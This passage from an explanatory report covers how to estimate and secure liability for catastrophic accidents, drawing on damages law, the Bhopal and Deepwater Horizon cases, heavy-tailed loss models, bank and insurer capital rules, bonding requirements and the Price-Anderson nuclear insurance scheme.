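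Courts base damages for a death on what the survivors have lost. In most American states, a family can claim the income and services that the dead person would have provided, and often something for lost companionship, but usually nothing for what life was worth to the person who died. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which Congress set up in 2001, used a broadly similar method and paid families an average of about $2.1 million per death, after deducting life insurance and similar payments. Damages on this scale may be reasonable compensation for a family's financial loss, but they are too low to make a firm take proper care, even if it can easily pay them.

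Property damage is simpler to value, since the loss is the cost of repair or the fall in market value. An estimator should not add a destroyed factory's future profits to its full market value, because the market value already includes them. A business's loss of trade can be larger than the loss to society, since a closed restaurant's customers may eat next door instead.

### From harm to damages

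Suppose an explosion at the hypothetical chemical company kills 100 people and seriously injures 1,000. It also destroys $400 million of property and costs local businesses $600 million in profits that no other business gains. The table compares this harm with what a court might award, using illustrative awards of $4 million per death and $1 million per injury.

| Loss | Harm ($ million) | Damages ($ million) | Reason for the difference |
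|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,420 | 400 | Awards cover mainly the family's loss |
| Injuries | 1,490 | 800 | Lower awards, and 200 people cannot prove the cause |
| Property | 400 | 400 | None |
| Lost profits | 600 | 400 | Some businesses suffered no physical damage |
| **Total** | **3,910** | **2,000** | |

Claimants normally have to show that the company more likely than not caused their injury. That is fairly easy after an explosion but hard after a leak whose effects appear years later. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people near a plant would get a certain cancer anyway, and a leak raises the number to 15. The leak caused a third of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is only one in three, so all 15 may lose their claims. If the leak had raised the number to 25, that chance would have been 60%, and the company might have had to pay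 all 25, including the 10 it did not harm.

Courts sometimes relax the rule that plaintiffs must prove which defendant caused their injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy could not identify which company made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that AI systems also make causation hard to prove, because they are opaque and several firms in different countries may build and deploy each one.

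The law bars some claims regardless of the evidence. American employees injured at work generally receive fixed benefits and cannot sue their employer. Courts often refuse to compensate businesses that lost trade but suffered no physical damage, a rule the US Supreme Court applied to shipping in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). The deadline for suing may also pass before a person discovers an injury.

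A statutory cap can matter more than all these rules together. If the law limited the chemical company's liability to $500 million, the company would not owe the other $1.5 billion of damages. *Punitive damages*, which courts add to punish serious misconduct, increase liability. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), a case about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Court limited punitive damages under federal maritime law to the amount of the compensation and cut a $2.5 billion award to about $500 million. Punitive damages equal to the compensation would raise the chemical company's bill to $4 billion, eight times what it would owe under the cap.

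Punitive damages can also correct for claims that never succeed. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that if a firm escapes liability half the time, courts should double the damages when they find it liable, so that on average it pays for the harm it does. But courts mostly base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, so an estimator can't assume they will make up the difference between harm and compensation.

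### Deepwater Horizon and Bhopal

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that a federal court later put at 3.19 million barrels. Valued at $9.1 million each, the deaths come to about $100 million, a tiny part of the harm. Using a survey of American households, Bishop and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2017 that the public would have paid $17.2 billion to prevent the damage to nature. The 2016 settlement between the oil company BP, the federal government and five Gulf states included up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, about half of that estimate.

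BP's total bill was much larger, at about $65 billion in pre-tax charges by early 2018, including the clean-up, payments to businesses and residents, and criminal and civil penalties. At the time of the accident, US law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs. BP promised not to rely on the cap, and a judge's later finding of gross negligence would have removed it anyway. An analyst who relied only on the statute in 2009 would have underestimated the potential liability by tens of billions of dollars.

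On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Indian authorities later recognised 5,295 deaths for compensation, and campaigners put the toll much higher. The Indian government took over the victims' claims and sought $3.3 billion. An American judge sent the case to India in 1986, and in 1989 the Indian Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, about 14% of the claim. By 2003 the authorities had awarded compensation to roughly 570,000 people, so the original settlement comes to about $825 per recipient.

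The American value of a statistical life would put the deaths alone at $75 billion. That value is too high for India in 1984, because people with lower incomes can pay less to reduce a risk. But even a twentieth of that value, $710,000 per death, gives a total of nearly $3.8 billion, which is eight times the settlement and doesn't include injuries. In 2023 the Indian Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more money from the company.

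Union Carbide paid a small fraction of the damages claimed against it, while BP paid hundreds of times the statutory cap. An estimate of liability should therefore cover a range of legal outcomes as well as a range of physical harm. The low end should apply current law in the least generous jurisdiction where victims might have to sue. The high end should assume gross negligence and no cap.

### Frequency, severity and value at risk

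The estimate depends on both *frequency*, which is how often accidents happen, and *severity*, which is how the cost varies from one accident to another. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the expected yearly loss, but a firm that holds only that amount will be far short in the year of an accident. Regulators therefore often use *value at risk*, the loss that a firm has only a small, stated probability of exceeding.

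Value at risk can completely miss the largest potential loss. Suppose plant A has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million accident, while plant B has a 1.9% chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion one. At the 99% level, value at risk is $50 million for both plants, because each has less than a 1% chance of losing more than that.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1% of years. For plant A, it is still $50 million. For plant B, a tenth of those years bring a loss of $5 billion and the rest a loss of $50 million, so the average is $545 million. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace value at risk with expected shortfall for banks' trading losses, to take better account of extreme losses. Expected shortfall is a better measure of catastrophe, but unlike value at risk,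 it requires an estimate of how bad the worst cases could be.

### The effect of a heavy tail

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing an event that costs at least $1 billion, and that larger losses follow a *Pareto distribution*, a standard way to describe a heavy tail. If x is a loss in billions of dollars, and at least 1, the chance that the year's loss will exceed it is

0.01 × x^(−α)

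The *tail exponent*, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 2, the chance of exceeding $10 billion is a hundredth of the chance of exceeding $1 billion. It is a tenth when α is 1 and about a fifth when α is 0.7. Setting the formula equal to 0.001 gives the 99.9% value at risk, x = 10^(1/α). The 99.99% value at risk is 100^(1/α).

| Tail exponent | 99.5% value at risk | 99.9% value at risk | 99.99% value at risk | Expected yearly loss if no event can cost more than $1 trillion |
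|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $10 billion | $20 million |
| 1 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $79 million |
| 0.7 | $2.7 billion | $27 billion | about $720 billion | $241 million |

The last column needs a limit because the average loss is infinite at exponents of 1 and below. At an exponent of 1, events that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the average cost of an event. Events between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as likely but about ten times as expensive, so they also add $2.3 billion. Each later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total never stops growing. At an exponent of 0.7, each range adds about twice as much as the one before. At 2, each range adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the average is finite, at $2 billion per event.

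Real losses have an upper limit because there is only so much to destroy, but the estimate depends on where the analyst sets that limit. With a tail exponent of 0.7, lowering the limit from $1 trillion to $100 billion cuts the expected yearly loss from $241 million to $109 million. Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, also depends on the limit. With a limit of $1 trillion, it is about $6 billion for an exponent of 2, $56 billion for an exponent of 1 and $202 billion for an exponent of 0.7.

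At an exponent of 0.7, a judgment-proof firm with $5 billion of assets has an expected yearly loss of only about $31 million, roughly an eighth of the cost to society. A firm could therefore model its own finances soundly and never notice the heavy tail.

The exponent is also very hard to estimate for an event that has never happened, because nobody can reliably tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-500 chance without a long record. If the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 1 in 1,000, the exponent is 1 and the 99.99th-percentile loss is $100 billion. If the chance is 1 in 500, the exponent is about 0.7 and the 99.99th-percentile loss is $720 billion.

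### How banks modelled legal losses

The Basel rules treat a bank's losses from fines and lawsuits as part of *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Operational risk includes settlements and punitive damages but not damage to a bank's reputation. Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk* reproduces the text of Basel II, which offered banks three methods of calculating capital for these losses. The most sophisticated method let a bank use its own model, with its supervisor's approval.

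The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* set the target at roughly the 99.9% value at risk over one year. It left the choice of statistical distribution to the bank but required four ingredients:

1. At least five years of the bank's own losses, or three when it first adopted the method.
2. Losses at other banks, especially where the bank might suffer rare but severe losses of its own.
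3. Experts' assessments of plausible severe events, including several at once.
4. Adjustments for changes in the business and its controls.

A common method was to fit one distribution to the number of losses and another to their size, simulate many thousands of years, and find the loss exceeded in one year out of 1,000. Five years of records contain almost no information about such a loss, so the result depended heavily on the distribution the bank chose. The Committee acknowledged that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where the tail was heavy and losses were few, and that banks might then have to rely more on scenarios.

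In 2004 Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy reported tail estimates for losses that the Committee had collected from 89 banks. In six of eight lines of business, the estimates implied an infinite average loss. Estimates from a single year's data are uncertain, but the exponents of 1 and 0.7 in the Pareto example are well within the range that researchers have found in practice.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed dropping banks' own models for operational risk. The models were complex, and banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results, which had weakened confidence in capital ratios generally. The Committee agreed on a replacement in December 2017, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Operational risk standardised approach*.

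### The standard formula and its loss multiplier

The new rule starts from the *business indicator*, a measure of a bank's income from lending, services and trading, averaged over three years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* sets a baseline of 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion therefore has a baseline of €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million.

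The bank then multiplies the baseline by a factor that reflects its past losses. Its *loss component* is 15 times its average yearly operational losses over ten years. OSFI's *Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR)* (2023), the Canadian version, writes the multiplier as

ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ baseline)^0.8)

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When the loss component equals the baseline, the multiplier is exactly 1.

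Suppose the bank has lost an average of €18 million a year over the past ten years. Its loss component is €270 million, so it needs €270 million of capital. It then pays €500 million to settle a lawsuit, which raises its average annual loss to €68 million.

| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
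| €68 million | €1,020 million | 1.53 | €413 million |

The settlement raises the requirement by €143 million, but only after the bank has lost the €500 million. A pending lawsuit generally enters the calculation when the bank books a provision, so the accounting rules for probable losses delay the increase here too.

National supervisors may set the multiplier at 1 for every bank and ignore past losses. Australia does this, while Canada counts past losses, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The American proposals of March 2026 would base the charge on business volume and reduce it for activities where regulators have observed lower losses, such as investment management. Mondaq explains that the agencies want to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of the models. American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* reports critics' warnings that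 less capital could increase the risk to the financial system.

Basing the requirement on past losses is reasonable when losses are frequent. A bank that keeps paying for mis-sold products probably has weak controls, and a higher requirement gives it a reason to improve them. The multiplier works poorly for unprecedented disasters, however, because a firm with a clean ten-year record would have a requirement 46% below the baseline even if that record did not show that it was safe. The Canadian rule limits this problem a little, since a bank without ten years of good-quality data cannot use a multiplier below 1.

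The baseline would not suit the chemical company either. If it earned $600 million a year and its supervisor treated that as the business indicator, it would need $72 million against a $2 billion liability. Income is a usable guide to a bank's routine legal losses because larger banks have more customers who might sue, but it is a very poor guide to what a chemical company keeps in its storage tanks.

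### The one-in-200 standard for insurers

Since 2016, the EU's Solvency II regime has required insurers to hold enough capital to cover their 99.5% value at risk over one year. If its estimates are right, an insurer should therefore survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate the requirement with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, its own model. The 99.5% level is lower than the 99.9% that Basel II required of banks' models, but the two are not directly comparable because Solvency II applies to the insurer's whole business, while the Basel figure covered only operational losses.

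In the Pareto example, the 99.5% value at risk ranges only from $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion across the three exponents, while the 99.99% value at risk ranges from $10 billion to $720 billion. The tail hardly affects the 99.5% figure, which makes it easier to estimate but less useful against a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of the event were 0.4% instead of 1%, the 99.5% value at risk would be zero.

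A one-in-200 standard makes most sense for an insurer with many independent risks. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the 99.9% value at risk is about $21 million, because a year with many accidents is extremely unlikely. But if all 1,000 customers use the same component, and a fault in it has a 1% chance of injuring all of them, the expected total is still $10 million and the 99.9% value at risk is $1 billion. An estimator who assesses each customer separately will miss this difference.

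Software makes this kind of shared fault realistic. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud failures, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike corrected the update within hours, and a fault that takes weeks to find could do far more damage.

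### Catastrophe models and scenarios

Insurers estimate hurricane and earthquake losses with *catastrophe models*. For hurricanes, a model generates thousands of possible storms, places each on a map of insured buildings and estimates the damage from the wind speed and the type of construction. It then applies the policy terms. The result is a curve showing the yearly probability that losses will exceed any given amount. Insurers adopted these models widely after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost them about $15.5 billion and put at least eleven of them out of business. Many insurers had based their estimates on their own recent claims, from a period with few severe storms in Florida.

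Catastrophe models can describe storms larger than any on record because meteorologists understand how storms form and engineers have tested how buildings fail. An estimator needs comparable knowledge of a new technology to simulate it usefully. To estimate losses from a fault shared by many customers, the estimator also needs a list of who uses which component and what would happen if it failed, but few suppliers have one.

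Without a causal model, a record free of accidents is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If accidents happen independently with the same probability each year, 20 years without one are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of up to about 14%. To rule out a chance above 0.1%, an industry would need about 3,000 years of operation without an accident, for example 100 similar plants for 30 years each. Even that record would not help if the technology had changed during that time.

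*Scenario analysis* breaks an accident into steps. Suppose a tank has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the alarm has a 10% chance of failing and the wind has a 20% chance of blowing towards the town. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that gas will reach the town without warning. But if the leak is caused by a power cut that also disables the alarm, the chance is 1 in 500. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used this method for nuclear plants, and a review panel under Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The Federal Aviation Administration uses a related calculation, *maximum probable loss*, to set insurance for space launches.

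An analyst can include a shared fault directly in a scenario by assuming that it hits every customer at once and adding up the damage. Writing scenarios requires people who know the system well enough to list the ways it could fail, and any failure they don't think of is left out. The Basel rules on internal models required banks to check their scenarios against actual losses over time. For an event that has never happened, a firm can check only the individual steps that would lead to it, such as how often alarms fail in tests.

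### Asking experts

When there are no records and the scenarios contain steps that nobody can measure, probabilities have to come from expert judgement. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a way to collect it from people who may have reasons to lie. The method is meant for a government scheme that would cover AI developers for disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer a risk-based fee. A government agency would estimate the damage from each type of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

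The survey would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An expert gets a higher score for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether the yearly chance of a disaster exceeds 1%. Everyone predicts that 20% of experts will say yes, but 30% do. The score for "yes" is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and the score for "no" is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

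People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so reporting it honestly should earn the best score. This works only if the expert thinks most of the others are honest too. The method also lets a developer reveal how dangerous it thinks its work is without disclosing technical secrets.

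Developers would still want low fees, which would give them a reason to understate risk. To counter this, Trout proposes large rewards for honest answers, a majority of independent experts, and fines for collusion. He also suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. That removes the direct reason to understate risk, but as he notes, a developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

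A deeper problem is that the scoring compares experts only with each other, not with the facts. If they all share a mistaken belief, their honest answers will score well but the estimate will be wrong. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, an older method used in nuclear safety, the organisers first ask experts questions to which they already know the answers, then give more weight to the experts who do well. This tests accuracy, but an expert who is good at predicting valve failures may be no better than others at predicting an unprecedented disaster.

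Trout's division of labour also leaves the agency with the harder part of the problem. In the Pareto example, every firm has the same 1% chance of an event, but the loss at 99.99% ranges from $10 billion to $720 billion. A survey should therefore ask for the chance that the loss exceeds each of several amounts, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and publish the spread of answers as well as the average. For a fault that could injure many customers at once, it should ask about the total loss across all of them. A larger panel will not make the estimate much more reliable if the experts all learned about the product from the same few tests.

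## Deciding how much must be held and what counts

An estimate of liability is a range of amounts, but a law must set one figure, list what firms may use to meet it, and specify what happens if they fall short. American regulators have made these choices for nuclear reactors, space launches, oil wells, coal mines and trucks. They use the term *financial assurance* for the money or promises that a firm must show. Congress designed only the nuclear scheme for a catastrophe on the scale of Fukushima, so the others are more useful for deciding how to draft a requirement than how large to make it.

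### A fixed sum or one that varies with risk

A fixed sum is easy to check, but it lets a firm take on more risk without providing more security. On US federal land, for example, an operator of oil and gas wells must plug each well and restore the land when production ends. An operator that goes bankrupt or disappears before doing so leaves *orphan wells*. Operators post bonds to cover this risk, and one *blanket bond* can cover all of an operator's wells in a state. Before 2024 the minimum blanket bond was $25,000. That was $250 a well for an operator with 100 wells, and adding another well did not raise the minimum.

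Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a federal estimate from 2019 that bonds averaged $2,122 per well. Plugging a well costs $35,000 to $200,000, according to Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM’s Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*, so the average bond would have paid for 1% to 6% of the work. When 2021 ended, federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 known orphan wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026).

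The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a formula for most reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. Under the rules in the eCFR, the operator must show $185 for each kilowatt of heat the reactor may produce, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for the population nearby. To find the factor, the operator divides the population of every district within about 16 miles by the square of its distance in miles, then adds the results. A town of 10,000 people counts as 2,500 if it is two miles away and as 100 if it is ten miles away. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat starts at $46.25 million, and a population total of 2,600 gives a factor of 1.2, which raises the requirement to $55.5 million.

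The formula uses two facts that plainly affect how much harm an accident would do, and nobody has to estimate the chance of one. But the requirement is capped at $74 million, so this operator's requirement would rise by only a third even if a city were next door.

In February 2025, Utah's regulator proposed a simpler adjustment for oil wells. An operator could use a blanket bond only if it produced enough oil and gas each year and kept a low share of wells at risk of being orphaned, according to comments from the Environmental Defense Fund (2025). Production is a rough stand-in for income, and the state already collects the figures.

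For commercial space launches, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a separate amount for each licence, the *maximum probable loss*. The eCFR defines this as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that a launch can reasonably be expected to cause. For harm to the public, the test includes any loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. For government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Suppose the FAA's analysis of a launch gives these results:

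| Harm to the public of at least | Chance per launch |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $90 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 500 million |

The maximum probable loss is $90 million, and the company must buy that much liability insurance. With 200 such launches a year, a loss above the insured amount should occur about once in 50,000 years if the analysis is right. The law caps the requirement at $500 million for harm to the public, or at whatever insurers offer at a reasonable price if that is less.

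The method suits rockets because a rocket carries a known amount of fuel along a planned path, and analysts can count the people underneath. But Congress worried that errors could leave the government exposed or make companies buy too much insurance, so it told the FAA to evaluate the method. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the FAA's evaluation did not fully do what Congress had asked.

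### Keeping the figure up to date

A company that carries ordinary freight between American states in heavy trucks must have at least $750,000 of liability cover. Congress set that minimum in a 1980 law, and it took full effect in 1985 and still applied in 2025. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so an equivalent minimum would now be about $2.3 million. The $750,000 minimum is about 5% of the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. Carriers of the most dangerous bulk cargoes need $5 million, which is also unchanged.

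The truck regulator began work on raising the minimum in 2014 and gave up in 2017. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted to raise it to $2 million, but the final law left the increase out. Truckers object that damages exceed the minimum in fewer than 1% of crashes, which is a fair point about the cost of insuring every truck for more. But those are the crashes in which victims go unpaid.

The well bonds went even longer without an update. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal oil and gas leases, raised its minimums in 2024 for the first time in over 60 years, according to its *BLM ensures fair taxpayer return, strengthens accountability for oil and gas operations*. The minimum bond for one lease rose from $10,000 to $150,000, and the minimum statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000. A dollar in 1960 was worth about $10.95 in today's money, so inflation alone would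 have raised the lease bond to about $110,000. Because the whole increase came at once, small operators had a strong reason to fight it.

They have been winning. The BLM first postponed the statewide deadline to June 2027 (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). Then, in June 2026, it proposed a return to the old amounts, arguing that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, and that it can still raise an individual operator's bond when it reviews the risk (*Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026). Under its current policy, it already requires a bond for the full cost from operators with more than half their wells idle. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government, added that surety companies had not eased the burden on small operators.

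Case-by-case increases are better targeted than a uniform minimum. But the BLM already had the power to raise individual bonds when the average was $2,122 per well, and it mostly didn't. A review may also identify a risky operator only after it has become too weak financially to buy a larger bond.

New Mexico's State Land Office, by contrast, raised the minimum bond on state trust land in September 2026 from between $10,000 and $25,000 to $150,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). The office expected oil companies to sue, so it first asked a court to confirm its authority. The new bond would cover one well at the office's plugging estimate of at least $100,000. It would not cover one at the estimate in a legislative report, which put the cost of 1,400 abandoned wells at $700 million to $1.6 billion, or at least $500,000 each.

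Automatic indexing would have avoided most of these disputes. The law requires the NRC to adjust the amount that nuclear reactor owners must pay after an accident every five years to account for inflation. The NRC made the latest adjustment in 2023 without a new vote in Congress.

### What may count towards the requirement

A regulator must decide whether to accept instruments such as a *letter of credit*, which is a bank's promise to pay a stated sum on demand.

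| Form of assurance | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds in a trust | The trust | Expensive, because the money cannot be used in the business |
| Letter of credit | A bank | Uses up the firm's ability to borrow, and the bank may not renew it |
| Liability insurance | An insurer | Exclusions, cancellation and disputes over cover |
| Surety bond | A surety, which then claims from the firm | Weak firms may have to post collateral or may find no surety |
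| Parent guarantee | The parent company | The parent may fail at the same time |
| Financial test | The firm itself | Nobody sets any money aside |

Suppose the chemical company must show that it can pay $100 million. If it puts cash in a trust that earns 4% when it could earn 10% in the business, it loses $6 million a year. A surety bond at 2% costs $2 million a year. A financial test, which only requires the company to prove from its accounts that it could pay, costs little more than the accountant's fee. Firms therefore prefer the test, although it protects victims least.

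Insurance rules also need careful wording, because a policy that excludes the most likely disaster could satisfy a badly drafted one. American truck policies must carry a federal endorsement that makes the insurer pay injured people up to the required minimum even if the policy excludes the crash, for example because the trucker never listed the vehicle. The insurer can then recover the money from the trucker, so the two argue over coverage only after the victims have been paid. A rule for harms that are slow to appear should also say which policy pays, since many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and an injury may appear ten years later.

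### Wrong-way risk

*Wrong-way risk* is the risk that an asset will lose value because of the disaster it is supposed to pay for. If the chemical company met its requirement by putting its own shares in a trust, an explosion that ended the business would make the shares worthless.

Shares in large firms can lose almost as much value even when the firm survives. Shares in Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, lost more than 90% of their value within three months of the 2011 accident. BP's shares fell by more than half in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Securities issued by a borrower are likely to lose value when the borrower is in trouble, so the Basel rules do not let a bank count them as collateral for that borrower's loan.

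A firm's promise to pay is no better as security than its own shares, and a parent's guarantee adds little if the subsidiary is the parent's main business. Shares in competitors are also poor security, because an accident at one plant may lead the government to close them all. Even an outside insurer can be a wrong-way risk if it has covered every firm in an industry and they all use the same faulty component. A regulator can allow for this by valuing each asset at what it would be worth the day after the disaster. Treasury bills would count in full, a diversified share fund at a discount, and the firm's own shares at zero.

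American coal regulators instead accepted the firms' own promises. A 1977 law requires a mining company to post a bond large enough for the state to restore the land if the company does not. States may let a company with sound accounts use a *self-bond*, which is its own promise with no surety or collateral behind it. One way to qualify under the federal rules is to have:

- tangible net worth of at least $10 million;
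- debts and other liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth; and
- current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities.

Self-bonds may not exceed 25% of the company's tangible net worth in the United States. This limit falls as the company's finances weaken. A company with $4 billion of tangible net worth can self-bond for $1 billion. If it does so, and then coal prices collapse and it writes off $3 billion of mines, the limit drops to $250 million. The company must then find $750 million of new security when lenders are least willing to help.

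Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016 with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified to self-bond and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The state settled for a $61 million claim that would rank ahead of most other creditors' claims, and let the mines stay open.

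Taxpayers didn't have to pay for the clean-up because the companies reorganised and replaced these self-bonds, mostly with surety bonds. The companies could do this only because investors still wanted the mines. If coal prices had stayed at their lowest, the slump that ruined the companies would also have left nobody willing to take over the clean-up. In 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds from companies, but it withdrew the advice in 2017. The Government Accountability Office suggested in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding, which was still legal in 2025.

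### Who checks, and what happens on a shortfall

Nuclear operators must prove to the NRC that they have cover before they get a licence. An operator that relies on insurance must file the policy and the insurers' certificate. One that relies on its own resources must file three years of audited accounts, plus recent figures if the last accounts are more than 90 days old. An operator needs the NRC's approval to swap one form of security for another. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the operator must show that it has renewed or replaced it. If the cover is inadequate, the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence.

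The truck rules require the insurer to give the regulator 30 days' notice before it cancels a policy. This is a better model than relying on the firm to report, because an insurer has less reason than a struggling firm to hide a lapse in coverage.

The threat of closure works for trucking companies but is a poor one where a firm needs its income to pay for its own clean-up. Wyoming kept Alpha's mines open because a closed mine earns nothing towards restoring the land. A closed reactor, similarly, still needs staff to cool its fuel. A regulator in that position needs milder steps that start earlier, such as the dividend limits that apply when a bank runs down its capital buffer. It could also ask for replacement security in stages while the firm can still buy it.

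### Price-Anderson

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for harm to the public from an American nuclear accident. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024, extending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) authority to cover new reactors through 2065. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts for large reactors, and the NRC's rules still had the same figures in August 2026.

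| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | about $0.8 billion |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No fixed amount |

The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident. If damages were $2 billion, the insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would split the other $1.5 billion equally, at about $15.8 million per reactor. If damages were $10 billion, each reactor's share would be $100 million. But no owner has to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims would wait into the fifth year for the last of the money, or into the seventh if each reactor's share were the full $158 million.

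Sharing the cost raises far more money than any single owner could, but it does little to make owners more careful, because the owner that causes an accident pays the same 1/95th of the second layer per reactor as every other owner. Owners do have a reason to watch one another, and in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

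The second layer also carries wrong-way risk. Within fourteen months of the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had stopped. If the United States did the same after an accident, owners would owe $158 million per reactor while their reactors earned nothing. Owners must show each year how they would pay, and the rules accept a surety bond, a letter of credit or government securities held in escrow. They also accept accounts showing that the owner could raise the cash from operations within three months, but a national shutdown would undermine this option. If an owner does not pay, the NRC may pay for it and take a claim over all its property, which protects victims but leaves the government with the bad debt.

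The scheme has never faced a large test. Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, roughly half the $140 million of cover then available. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

### What a liability cap does

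The liability cap protects a reactor's owner, which would otherwise owe everything above the limit of its insurance policy. The insurer does not need the cap, because the policy limit already restricts its losses. Congress adopted the cap because utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk unlimited liability, and the industry still says it would build no new reactors without one.

Other parts of the scheme make the first layer easier to insure. The policy covers whoever is liable, including suppliers, and ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. An insurer therefore knows the most it can lose from one accident and can commit more money. Insurers also combine their capacity in a single pool. In 2025 the average single-reactor site paid $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover. At that price, insurers must expect to pay the full amount for such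 a site no more than about once in 450 years, and less often once smaller claims and expenses are included.

A cap leaves losses above it with victims or taxpayers, and the size of those losses depends on how heavy the tail is. The table applies a $10 billion cap to the earlier example, in which a firm has a 1% chance each year of causing at least $1 billion of harm and no event can cause more than $1 trillion.

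| Tail exponent | Expected yearly loss | Below the cap | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $19 million | $1 million (5%) |
| 1 | $79 million | $33 million | $46 million (58%) |
| 0.7 | $241 million | $43 million | $198 million (82%) |

With an exponent of 1, damages would exceed the cap in only one year in 1,000, but people outside the firm would bear more than half of the expected harm because the cap, in effect, makes even a rich firm judgment-proof by law.

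Critics call this gap a subsidy. Supporters answer that the scheme guarantees victims money they might not otherwise get, or not as quickly. Both can be right, since the $15.5 billion is more than most utilities could pay alone and less than a very bad accident would cost. The Congressional Research Service compares it with Fukushima, where damages to the public have passed $90 billion. An American accident involving three reactors at one site would count as three incidents in the second layer, which would raise the total cap to $47.8 billion. If damages matched Fukushima's, at least $42 billion would go uncompensated unless Congress paid it.

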